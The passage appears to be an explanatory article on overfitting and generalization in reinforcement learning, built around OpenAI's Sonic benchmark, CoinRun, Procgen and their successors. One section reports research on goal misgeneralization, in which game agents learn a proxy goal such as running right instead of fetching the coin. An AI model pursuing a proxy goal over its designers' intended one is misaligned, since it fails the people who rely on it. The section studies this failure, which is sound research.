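The function *f* produces what looks the same in every level, such as Sonic, the monsters and the items. The function *g* produces what is specific to level θ, such as its background, and *h* combines the two into one picture. In the model, only *g* changes from level to level. The rules and the best actions stay the same, so if an agent does worse on a new level, the cause must be something it sees. The researchers call this *observational overfitting*.

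The model also gives a more exact definition of the generalization gap. If *R*(π, θ) is the average reward that policy π earns on level θ, the gap for a policy trained on *n* levels is

[*R*(π, θ₁) + … + *R*(π, θₙ)] / *n* − E[*R*(π, θ)],

where E stands for the average over every level that could occur. Nobody can test an agent on all of those, so researchers estimate the second term from a sample of held-out levels.

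For example, suppose the correct output is always some number *x*, and the agent outputs *a* times a reading from *f* plus *b* times a reading from *g*. On the only training level, both readings equal *x*, so the output is correct whenever *a* and *b* add up to 1. If both weights start at 0, training raises them equally and stops at 0.5 each, because no error is left to correct. On a new level whose background moves the opposite way, the reading from *g* is −*x*, so the output is 0.5*x* − 0.5*x* = 0 and the agent does nothing. The weights *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 would have worked on both levels, but training did not favor them because they were no more accurate on the training level.

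For a simple one-step control problem, the researchers proved that standard training cannot remove the part of a policy that depends on *g*, so a gap is unavoidable. In a longer version of the problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant, level-specific inputs, so quadrupling those inputs roughly doubled the gap.

The design of the network also affected what agents learned. In one test, agents saw only the output of *g*, so they could succeed only by memorizing each level. NatureCNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorize two but not five, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorize even two. On new levels the order was reversed, and the largest network did best. These results suggest that a network's structure can steer training toward solutions that carry over to new levels, even though a bigger network has more room to memorize.

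*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) separates two forms of the problem. It divides an agent into a part that extracts features from the image and a part that chooses actions from those features. The first part can keep too much, for example the clouds as well as the enemies, so that the second part treats the same situation under different clouds as new. Retraining the second part might be enough to fix this. The first part can also keep too little, for example only the timer. No way of choosing actions can then make up for the missing enemies, so the agent has to learn to extract different features.

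One remedy is to vary the background during training, but how it varies matters. Song, Choi and colleagues, in *A Simple Framework for Generalization in Visual RL under Dynamic Scene Perturbations* (2024), examined agents that controlled a simulated running cheetah. One existing method blended random photographs into the training images, but its saliency maps still highlighted the ground more than the cheetah. The method kept the same photograph still for several frames, while the real ground continued to move in step with the animal. Song and colleagues instead shifted the photograph in a random direction from frame to frame, which taught the agent that background movement was unrelated to reward. Together with a change to the network, this gave the best results to date on a set of tests with moving video backgrounds, though they did not test it on Sonic.

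### Memorizing the layout

An agent that ignores the timer and the clouds can still fail on a new level if it has memorized the old ones. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) measured how much an agent can memorize this way. It used small grid mazes in which two kinds of object add a point each, two others subtract a point each, and a key worth 0.1 ends the episode. A perfect score is 2.1. An agent that fails to take the key within 200 steps loses a point.

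The most revealing experiment randomized the rewards. Each object in a training maze had a 50% chance of having its reward permanently reversed in that maze, so a red diamond might always add a point in one maze and always subtract one in another. The diamond looked the same in both, so an agent could do well only by recognizing the whole maze and remembering which objects added points there. The new test mazes had ordinary rewards.

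The table gives average scores for the three best agents in the simplest mazes, which are open rooms.

| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: new mazes | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With random rewards, the agents came close to a perfect score on 1,000 mazes, so their networks could store a great deal about each one. But a network does not necessarily use this capacity. With normal rewards and the same number of mazes, the agents learned a rule that also worked almost perfectly in new mazes. The training scores for normal rewards are 2.1 in every row, so nobody could have told from them alone that the agents trained on ten mazes failed in other mazes.

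How much variety an agent needs also depends on the task. Cobbe and colleagues found a sizeable gap between training and test performance even after training on 20,000 harder mazes, where the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. The agent must also remember where it has been, so memorized layouts may not be the only cause of the gap.

The memorization in these experiments is more flexible than replaying a recorded sequence of buttons. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a "soft" lookup table, in which the agent responds to roughly where it is in a familiar maze. One of their agents trained on ten mazes with internal walls. In a training maze, it collected everything efficiently, even under sticky actions, which it handled by correcting its path. In a new maze, it picked up a nearby object and then stayed in the same corner until time ran out. When it started from a different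 place in a training maze, it struggled for the whole episode and achieved nothing.

The method that had exposed the Brute therefore failed to expose this agent. Random starting positions revealed the problem in that maze but not in the open rooms, where even badly overfitted agents kept high scores. The Sonic benchmark's milder delays would probably miss this kind of memorization too.

For Sonic, the evidence that agents memorized layouts is indirect. Joint PPO did far better on Spring Yard Act 2 in training than on Act 1 in the test, even though the acts share scenery and objects. This could be because the agent memorized Act 2 or because Act 1 is harder. The scoreboard experiment shows that an agent *can* earn 5,000 points mostly from memory, but not that agents with a full view of the screen did so. A direct test would be to move the starting point or rearrange the obstacles in a training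 level and see whether the agent could still cope.

### The right skills, the wrong goal

An agent can also handle new levels competently but fail because it pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in the platform game CoinRun, where the agent receives a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

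They call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had led to the same behavior, so both earned the same reward. The maze agent that never left its corner showed a failure of capability instead.

Counting coins can hide the error, because an agent running right often hits a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, against 55.5% for a baseline agent, and that the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The standard agent had trained on 100,000 different levels and learned to cope with new layouts, but because the coin was always at the end, no number of these levels could have taught it that the coin was the goal.

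Langosco and colleagues also checked what the agent was responding to. Besides choosing actions, their PPO agent estimated how much reward was still to come. The estimate was high at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible there. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the estimate peaked just in front of the wall, but the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials. The agent had learned to predict reward near the wall and to move right, and neither depended on the coin.

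The CoinRun result does not apply directly to Sonic, although the games look similar. Sonic agents are rewarded for moving right, so one that always runs right is pursuing the goal it was given. It may get stuck where the route doubles back, as in Labyrinth Act 2, but that is a failure to explore or plan. The Sonic experiments therefore offer no evidence of goal misgeneralization, and they couldn't easily have revealed it, because the finish line is to the right on both the training and test levels.

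### Which goal does an agent learn?

In CoinRun, a little variety in the coin's position during training can greatly change what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find them anywhere.

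Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where it was always in the upper right corner, and the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. As they gradually enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, the agent improved, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) why rare exceptions in training may not stop an agent from learning to go to the corner instead of the cheese. Suppose a perfect run is worth 1 point and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of the training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training never quite reaches the optimum, so it can easily stop at a policy this close to it. If the cheese is usually elsewhere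 after training, the same policy will usually fail.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own. An agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and up to 1 when it is not. A program that selects levels with high regret will keep choosing ones where the cheese is elsewhere until the agent learns to follow it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent that nearly minimizes its worst-case regret is also nearly optimal under any mix of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random selection but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

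This remedy needs levels where the two goals require different behavior, and a correct reward on those levels. Researchers can generate such levels for a maze, but the Sonic benchmark has a fixed set of 47. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning, without further rewards, on levels where the coin had been moved. In one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end of the level, this agent went back for the coin.

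Researchers have also begun to predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Afterward, each agent faced pairs of objects it had never seen together. Its choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted, for about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, which of the two it would choose more often.

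Shape usually mattered more than color. But Langosco and colleagues had found that color mattered more in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent learns to follow therefore seems to depend on details of the images and the network, and designers cannot assume it will be the one they intended.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, even for features that no longer brought reward. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for it grew stronger and the agent learned less about what was new. Fine-tuning on a Sonic level is also a second stage of training, so habits from the first 47 levels could persist too. That might help explain why joint PPO at first did worse on Star Light than an untrained network. However, unlike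 the Sonic agents, the maze agents had to learn a new goal in the second stage.

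## How many training levels does an agent need before it can handle new ones?

OpenAI's PPO agent overfitted to the Sonic benchmark's 47 training levels, but the benchmark was too small to establish how many would have been enough. The three games supplied only 58 suitable levels, so nobody could train an agent on 500 or 5,000 to see whether the overfitting stopped. Training on fewer levels would not have settled the question. An agent trained on 40 levels would probably do better than one trained on 10, but the extra 30 would also add new scenery and obstacles and change the average difficulty, so researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from the number of levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues wrote in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that agents had struggled to generalize from so few Sonic levels and that progress had been hard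 to measure.

OpenAI therefore turned to procedural generation, where an algorithm builds each level from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same level, and there are billions of seeds. Researchers can train one agent on 100 levels and another on 10,000 while keeping the game, the learning algorithm and the amount of practice the same. The test levels come from the same generator, so they are, on average, as hard as the training levels, and any sizeable gap between an agent's training and test scores is due to overfitting.

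### CoinRun

In December 2018, Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is a coin at the right-hand end of each generated level. The agent starts at the left end and dies if it touches an obstacle. The episode ends when the agent collects the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 timesteps. The generator first picks one of three difficulty settings, which affects the number, length and height of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear.

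The game is much simpler than Sonic, so existing algorithms could learn to finish nearly every level if they had enough levels to practice on. This avoided a problem with the Sonic results, where joint PPO had not mastered even its training levels.

Cobbe and colleagues used PPO to train agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. They trained another agent on an unlimited supply, and it saw about two million levels, each once. Every agent trained for 256 million timesteps, so those with fewer levels played each one more often. They then tested each agent zero-shot over 10,000 episodes. The table shows the percentage of levels in which the agent got the coin, for the small NatureCNN network and the deeper IMPALA network.

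| Training levels | NatureCNN: training levels | NatureCNN: new levels | IMPALA: training levels | IMPALA: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
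| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, more than twice as many as in the Sonic benchmark, both networks, IMPALA and NatureCNN, finished almost every training level but failed on a third of the new ones. The gap between their success rates on training and new levels fell below two percentage points at about 4,000 training levels for IMPALA and 16,000 for NatureCNN. IMPALA did no better than NatureCNN on new levels after training on 100 levels, but after training on 500 it solved ten percentage points more of them.

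More complicated games needed more levels. In RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the cells around it, the gap was 24 percentage points with 1,000 mazes and still 12 with 16,000. It shrank to about one point at 64,000 mazes and disappeared at 128,000.

CoinRun-Platforms scatters several coins around each level, so the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps. After training on 6,400 levels, the agent scored almost as well on new levels as on training levels, averaging 11.4 points and 11.7 points respectively. But both scores kept rising as the researchers added more levels, and reached about 16 with an unlimited supply. An agent can therefore stop overfitting long before it has seen enough levels to play its best.

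### Getting more out of 500 levels

Cobbe and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce overfitting without adding levels. Supervised learning researchers often use *regularization*, which means changing training to discourage a network from memorizing its examples. Reinforcement learning researchers had seldom used it, presumably because it has no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same. Cobbe and colleagues tried several regularization methods on agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels.

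| Change | How it works | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More layers, or more features per layer | IMPALA solved 80.3% of new levels, NatureCNN 70.5%; a larger IMPALA did better still |
| L2 regularization | Penalizes large weights in the network | Clearly narrowed the gap |
| Dropout | Switches off random parts of the network during training | Narrowed the gap, but less than L2 |
| Data augmentation | Covers random rectangles of the picture with random colors | Clearly improved scores on new levels |
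| Batch normalization | Rescales the signals inside the network to a standard range | Clearly improved scores on new levels |
| Added randomness | Replaces some of the agent's actions with random ones, or rewards it for varying its choices | Improved scores on new levels more than any other regularization method |

Combining L2, data augmentation and batch normalization worked only slightly better than using one of them alone, which suggests the three methods correct much the same problem. Cobbe and colleagues had little success adding randomness to that combination. The agents with dropout or added randomness trained for 512 million timesteps instead of 256 million because they learned more slowly, so their results are not perfectly comparable with the others.

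Randomness probably helps because it pushes the agent off its usual path, so the agent sees more of each level. But it doesn't prevent overfitting in every case. Zhang and colleagues had found that agents could memorize mazes even with sticky actions, and Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary a lot between games.

### Sixteen generated games

CoinRun was only one game, so in 2019 OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 games. In BigFish, the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, and in Heist, the player collects colored keys to reach a gem. The generator varies the artwork, the position or timing of objects, and, in many games, the layout.

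Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, for 200 million timesteps. In almost every game, the agents strongly overfitted to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. In a few games the gap was small from the start, but only because the agents played badly on both training and new levels.

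In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because easy levels teach skills that the agent then uses on hard ones. They also chose one very difficult level from each of eight games and trained a separate PPO agent on each. None of the agents had earned any reward after 200 million timesteps. A shortage of levels can therefore stop an agent from learning as well as from generalizing, which may partly explain why joint PPO did poorly on so many of the Sonic levels it trained on.

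Another experiment imitated the way Atari games present their levels. The agent always started on the same level and advanced only by finishing the current one, and a failure ended the episode. In most of the games, agents learned to get through the first several levels but rarely passed the 20th. When the researchers put the levels in random order, the same agents had learned almost nothing that worked elsewhere. Cobbe and colleagues called the training scores an "illusion of meaningful progress". The small number of levels and their fixed order probably both contributed, because the agents had seen very few levels and had seen the first far more often than the rest.

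Network size mattered here too. NatureCNN almost completely failed to learn. Versions of IMPALA with two and four times as many features per layer learned faster than the standard one and did better on new levels, even though the larger of the two has about 16 times as many weights as the standard version.

On Procgen, Rainbow lost the advantage it had on Sonic. With its usual settings it learned nothing useful, apparently because the levels varied so much that its updates became too erratic. After Cobbe and colleagues averaged the updates from eight parallel copies, Rainbow beat PPO in several games but was less consistent overall.

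Methods designed for fast adaptation also need many training levels. In *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2020) trained an agent that plays each level twice and can remember the first attempt during the second. They used Heist and a version of CoinRun in which the coin could be at either end. With enough training levels, the agent explored on its first attempt and went straight to the target on its second. But it needed up to 10,000 levels, about as many as an ordinary agent, to perform as well on new levels as on training levels. OpenAI had hoped for this kind of quick learning from only 47 training levels in its Sonic benchmark.

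### The 2020 Procgen competition

OpenAI and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest on Procgen from June to October 2020. Almost all of its rules differed from those of the Sonic contest.

| | Sonic contest, 2018 | Procgen competition, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Sonic | 16 public games and 4 secret ones |
| Entry | A finished agent | Code that trains an agent |
| Training levels | Any | 200 per game |
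| Training limit | None | 8 million timesteps and 2 hours per game |
| Practice on test levels | 1 million timesteps each | None |
| Test levels in the final | 11 | 1,000 per game |
| Final score | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |

The organizers chose 200 levels because, with that number, the generalization gap was neither too large nor too small to show improvement. They trained every entry from scratch themselves, so a team could not gain an advantage by training for longer. A second track had the same time limits but no limit on the number of levels. Both tracks tested agents on new levels, so comparing them shows roughly how much the limit on training levels reduced performance.

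Scores ran from about 0 to 1 in each game. If *R* is the agent's average reward, its score is

(*R* − *R*min) / (*R*max − *R*min),

where *R*max is roughly the best possible result and *R*min is what an agent can learn to earn without seeing the screen. In CoinRun these are 10 and 5, so an agent that collects the 10-point coin in 80% of levels averages 8 points and scores (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6.

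*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports that 545 people registered and the organizers evaluated 4,805 submissions. A team from the Toyota Research Institute won both tracks, scoring 0.61 with 200 levels and 0.77 with unlimited levels. The organizers' PPO program scored 0.20 and 0.37. Having only 200 levels thus lowered both programs' scores by about 0.16. The winner led the PPO program by about 0.4 whether or not levels were limited, so most of its advantage seems to have come from learning faster in the 8 million timesteps.

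The winner used Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), an extension of PPO that reuses experience more by partly separating choosing actions from predicting rewards. The winner also shifted the training images by random distances and penalized the agent for doing nothing. As in the Sonic contest, the runner-up tuned a standard algorithm. This team, from Microsoft Research, used ordinary PPO with L2 regularization and carefully chosen settings, and scored 0.53 on 200 levels. It found no benefit from data augmentation, batch normalization or dropout, all of which had helped in CoinRun.

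### Where scores stand in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually train on 200 easy levels for 25 million timesteps, or on 500 or 1,000 hard levels for longer. Scores have risen, largely because of better networks, but published scores under these limits are still well below 1.

Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, let the network process several frames together and gave it more features per layer. These changes reduced the average gap to a perfect score from 0.58 to 0.36, which matched or beat the best methods of the time.

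*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) changed a single step in IMPALA. The standard network keeps a separate value for each feature at each position in the picture, and more than 80% of its weights are in the layer that takes those values as input. Impoola instead averages each feature over the whole picture. The agent then reacted more consistently to an object wherever it appeared. The largest version scored 17% higher on new levels than IMPALA, with 35% fewer weights. One of the 2020 competitors had already reported that a similar change helped.

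Other recent work changes the learning algorithm or the image resolution. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (August 2026) reports an average of 0.40 on new levels for an improved algorithm related to DQN, against 0.33 for PPO. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) penalized PPO for learning complicated policies, which raised final scores on new levels in three games and sped up learning in a fourth. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) tested all 16 games with images of up to 112 by 112 pixels instead of the usual 64 by 64.

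World models, which had failed in the Sonic contest, have also become competitive. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the Dreamer agent averaged 66% on Procgen after 50 million timesteps, compared with 65% for PPG and 43% for PPO. These figures are not directly comparable with those above, which were measured after 25 million timesteps.

An average across games can also hide those in which the agent has learned nothing that transfers to new levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared random play on eight Procgen games with PPO agents trained for 8 million timesteps on 200 levels. On new levels, the agents clearly beat random play in five of the eight games. In Heist, the agent averaged 2.9 points and random play 3.2. Training for 25 million timesteps raised the Heist score on training levels to 6.9 but did not improve the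 score on new ones. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) likewise names Heist and Maze as the hardest Procgen games for generalization, where most methods had barely improved on random movement.

Keshari also found that a result can depend on how the agent uses its learned probabilities to choose actions. In Miner, a digging game, agents averaged 5.9 points on new levels when they chose actions at random according to those probabilities. The same agents scored 0.6 when they always took the most probable action, below the 1.2 from random play. One likely reason is that an agent that always makes the same choice can repeat a mistake forever. A team in the 2020 competition had noticed its agent getting stuck this way, and reduced the randomness without removing it.

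### A test on Mario

The closest recent equivalent to the Sonic experiments is *Stack more levels* (Arimura, Li and Togelius, 2026), which trained PPO agents on generated levels of Super Mario Bros., another side-scrolling console game, and tested them on 1,000 new ones. All the agents earned rewards for progress and for finishing. "Killers" earned extra for defeating enemies, and "collectors" for picking up coins and other items. The table shows how many of the new levels each agent finished at least once in ten attempts.

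| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 22% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 54% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 82% | 75% |
| 50,000 | 65% | 68% | 86% |

Training on ten times as many levels multiplied the runner's odds of winning by 3.7 on average. That would raise a 25% chance of finishing a level (odds of 1 to 3) to about 55%. The runner had almost leveled off by 10,000 levels, while the collector was still improving at 50,000 and the killer got worse. Every agent trained for the same total time, so more levels meant less practice on each, and Arimura and colleagues suggest that the killer needed more.

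The runner's reward is the most similar to Sonic's, and the runner finished the fewest new levels at every training set size. Stopping for coins or enemies may have taught the other agents to handle more situations. After training on 100 levels, the runner failed more than 90% of the new ones even with ten attempts at each, so it is not surprising that 47 levels were too few for Sonic.

### Do generated levels resemble designed ones?

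All of these tests used the same generator for their training and test levels. An agent could learn patterns in the generator's levels instead of how to play the game, and then fail on a level that a person designed. CoinRun agents, for instance, learned to go right instead of looking for the coin.

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues wrote level generators for four simple games, trained agents on a new generated level in every episode, and tested them on five human-designed levels of each game. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the maximum, for whichever of their two training methods did better on difficult generated levels.

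| Game | New generated levels | Human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63% | 62% |
| Zelda | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 14% |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% |

In Solarfox, where the player collects gems in an open field, the agents did equally well on generated and designed levels. In Frogs, a version of Frogger, they won more than half of the generated levels and none of the designed ones. In Zelda, agents trained on four designed levels averaged 1.9 points on the fifth, while those trained on an unlimited supply of generated levels scored no more than 1.0. This is only one test level, but it suggests that training on a few relevant levels can help more than training on any number of less relevant ones.

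Given this objection, figures such as 4,000 or 10,000 measure only how many levels an agent needs to learn what one generator produces, and Sonic's designers could have introduced an obstacle that no generator included. Still, if agents need thousands of levels to handle new ones of the same kind, they are unlikely to need fewer to handle levels that differ more.

Kirk and colleagues raise a related problem. A new seed changes the layout, artwork and enemies at once, so when an agent fails, researchers cannot tell which change caused it. They recommend combining random generation with features researchers can set. In a platform game, for example, researchers could train an agent on narrow pits and test it on wider ones, with everything else generated at random.

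## Did the Sonic result change how the field tests its agents?

The Sonic result only partly changed how the field tests its agents. OpenAI's idea of separate training and test levels led to CoinRun and Procgen, and testing agents on new environments is now an established specialty. But the criticism that motivated the contest predated it, and the contest's scores had little visible influence. The most popular benchmark is still a set of Atari games, and researchers usually test an agent on the same games they trained it on.

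### A warning from 2011

Seven years before the contest, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues described the problem in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011). They worried less about the agent than about the researcher who designs it, who can try any number of settings in a simulator and keep the ones that work. The algorithm then suits that one environment, and its score partly measures how much the designer already knew.

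Their extreme example was Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The best policy is well known, so a program with that policy built in would outscore every program that learned. They called this *environment overfitting*. In an earlier paper, *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers had complained that many results came from a very small set of environments and from settings found by ad hoc tuning.

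With joint PPO on Sonic, the trained network became too specialized, rather than the algorithm. Whiteson and colleagues thought this kind of overfitting was usually not a concern in reinforcement learning, because a simulator can supply fresh experience for every test. But every new run through a Sonic level has the same pits in the same places. The 2018 experiments showed that a network could memorize hundreds of such layouts.

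Their remedy was to test algorithms on several environments drawn at random from a defined range, so that designers could not know in advance which ones would come up. In the open version of this test, designers know the range and can practice on as many samples from it as they like. In the secret version, they receive only a fixed set of environments, and a trusted third party tests their agents on others. The secret version gives more protection but is hard to maintain for years, so they recommended it for competitions.

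OpenAI's contest was almost the same as the secret version, because its test levels were unpublished. The Sonic benchmark gave much weaker protection against overfitting, because its test levels were public. Procgen is closer to the open version.

Even the contest format had a precedent in the Reinforcement Learning Competitions, an earlier series that included a task in which the agent had to keep a simulated helicopter near a fixed point. Each trial had a different, unknown wind, and the agent had to adapt as it flew, much as the Sonic agents could keep learning on each test level. But tests of this kind were uncommon in 2011 and still rare when OpenAI took up the problem.

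### OpenAI's version of the complaint

By early 2018, people were joking that reinforcement learning was popular because it was the only area of machine learning where it was socially acceptable to train on the test set. The joke apparently began as a tweet, and a widely read essay repeated it that February. Two months later, Nichol and colleagues wrote that research in the field tended to "train on the test set". They put the phrase in quotation marks, so they probably expected readers to recognize it.

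OpenAI made a point closer to the one from 2011 in the contest announcement. It argued that testing agents where they trained rewards memorization and also favors algorithms with many hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. Each additional setting is another opportunity to fit the algorithm to the test.

Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI credited five earlier studies with finding transfer in video games or similar tasks. In one, an agent that had explored a single level of Super Mario Bros. did better on two other levels. But Nichol and colleagues thought the usual ways of measuring transfer were poor. Some researchers invented their own small tasks, which made it hard to compare methods. Others used Atari games, where the gains were typically fairly small.

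The Sonic benchmark offered a common standard, and the contest drew hundreds of teams to the problem of generalization, many more people than usually work on a new benchmark in its first two months.

### What did later researchers take from Sonic?

Several groups published work on overfitting in 2018, but the earliest can't have owed much to the contest. The maze study by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues appeared in April, the month the contest opened. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) followed in June with *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, on how to define and diagnose overfitting in tasks such as controlling simulated robots. They found that agents trained with more random seeds, and so under more varied conditions, did better in new conditions.

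In November, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) argued in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* that the standard environments were too simple. The original code of some Atari games takes up less than 100 kilobytes, while a robot's stereo camera can produce more than ten megabytes every second. They therefore played real video behind the Atari games, which let them train an agent with some videos and test it with others.

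They also turned collections of labeled photographs into games. The agent uncovers a hidden picture piece by piece and loses a little reward at each step where it misidentifies the picture. Because these collections already had separate training and test images, the games had the same split that supervised learning had used for years.

The paper also suggests why the problem had been easy to overlook. If a researcher changed the simulator between training and testing, others in the field assumed the experiment was about transfer learning. They therefore treated testing on something new as a separate topic rather than a check everyone had to make.

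The clearest sign of Sonic's influence is the CoinRun paper of December 2018, in which Cobbe and colleagues say they are working "in the same spirit as the Sonic Benchmark". They describe the benchmark's design but not the scores anyone achieved on it. Some of them had helped create the benchmark, so the paper is better evidence of influence inside OpenAI than on the rest of the field.

Outside OpenAI, the influence is harder to see. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) mentions the Sonic benchmark in one sentence, alongside CoinRun, as a test that uses new video game levels and allows further training on them. It credits Whiteson's group with recognizing the overfitting problem earlier. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018), which tested agents on altered Atari games, cites Whiteson's group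 in its review of related work but does not cite the Sonic benchmark.

The agents' general failure seems to have been the contest's most important result. OpenAI's researchers gave it as a reason for building Procgen, and that reason would have been the same if another team had won.

Few researchers seem to have used the Sonic levels themselves. The Google and MIT researchers who trained an agent on the scoreboard alone used them, but without the million timesteps of practice. The survey by Kirk and colleagues does not include the benchmark.

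The shortage of levels was a more basic limitation, and level generators soon removed it. It may also have mattered that users had to buy the Sonic games, while Procgen's were free and ran quickly.

### When is a familiar environment the right test?

Testing an agent where it trained is reasonable if it will only ever be used in that environment, because its score there is what its users need to know. Whiteson and colleagues therefore distinguish *fitting* an algorithm, which means adapting it to the situations it is meant for even if it gets worse at others, from overfitting, which means adapting it to the test at the expense of the situations it is meant for.

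A program that plays only chess is not overfitted just because it can't play Go. The same is true of a controller for a single industrial process that always runs under the same conditions. Adapting it to other factories might even make it worse at its job.

But few real tasks are as constant as that. A chess program that has learned to exploit one opponent may lose to another, even though the rules are the same. Machines wear out, and raw materials vary between deliveries. Whiteson and colleagues add that if a task involved only one environment, and researchers already knew everything about it, they could find a good policy by planning, without any learning.

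Most benchmark scores have no practical value in themselves. Nobody needs a program that gets a car out of the valley in Mountain Car. Researchers report these scores because they expect the algorithm to do well on other problems, so what matters is whether it does.

Another defense, which was also the rationale for the original Atari tests, is that the score is meant to judge a learning algorithm rather than a trained agent. Whiteson and colleagues accept that even a single familiar environment can give meaningful results if researchers make a good-faith effort not to exploit what they know about it. Such tests also take few resources to run, and researchers can compare a new algorithm with years of published scores.

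Even researchers acting in good faith can build their knowledge of an environment into an algorithm without noticing. Algorithms may also rank differently in another environment, as Rainbow and PPO did between Sonic and Procgen.

Testing agents where they trained can also hide the value of regularization, as Cobbe and colleagues and Farebrother's group both recognized. A method that stops a network from memorizing may slightly lower its score on the training levels, so it seems harmful if those are the only levels tested.

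The opposite can happen too, as Packer and colleagues found when they tested two methods designed for generalization. EPOpt concentrates training on the environments where the agent does worst, and RL² gives the agent a memory so that it can work out what kind of environment it is in.

The researchers used six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and made three versions of each by varying its physical properties. One version kept the usual values, another drew them at random from a moderate range, and a third used more extreme values. They could then test an agent on conditions like those it had trained on or outside that range.

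Ordinary PPO and a similar algorithm, A2C, generalized better overall than the versions with the special methods added. They handled new conditions fairly well inside the training range but less well outside it. EPOpt helped only in some combinations, and RL² was difficult to train. Methods designed to improve generalization therefore still need to be tested on new environments, though the result doesn't show that the ideas behind these methods are wrong.

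### How common are held-out tests?

On December 5, 2018, Pineau, a researcher at Facebook and McGill University, gave a talk titled *Reproducible, Reusable, and Robust Reinforcement Learning* at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It included a survey of 50 reinforcement learning papers published that year at NeurIPS and two other leading conferences. Only 10% of the papers had tested agents on any kind of held-out set, and 5% had checked whether their results were statistically significant.

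Many of these papers must have been written before the Sonic contest ended, so the 10% is better read as a starting point than as a measure of what the contest achieved.

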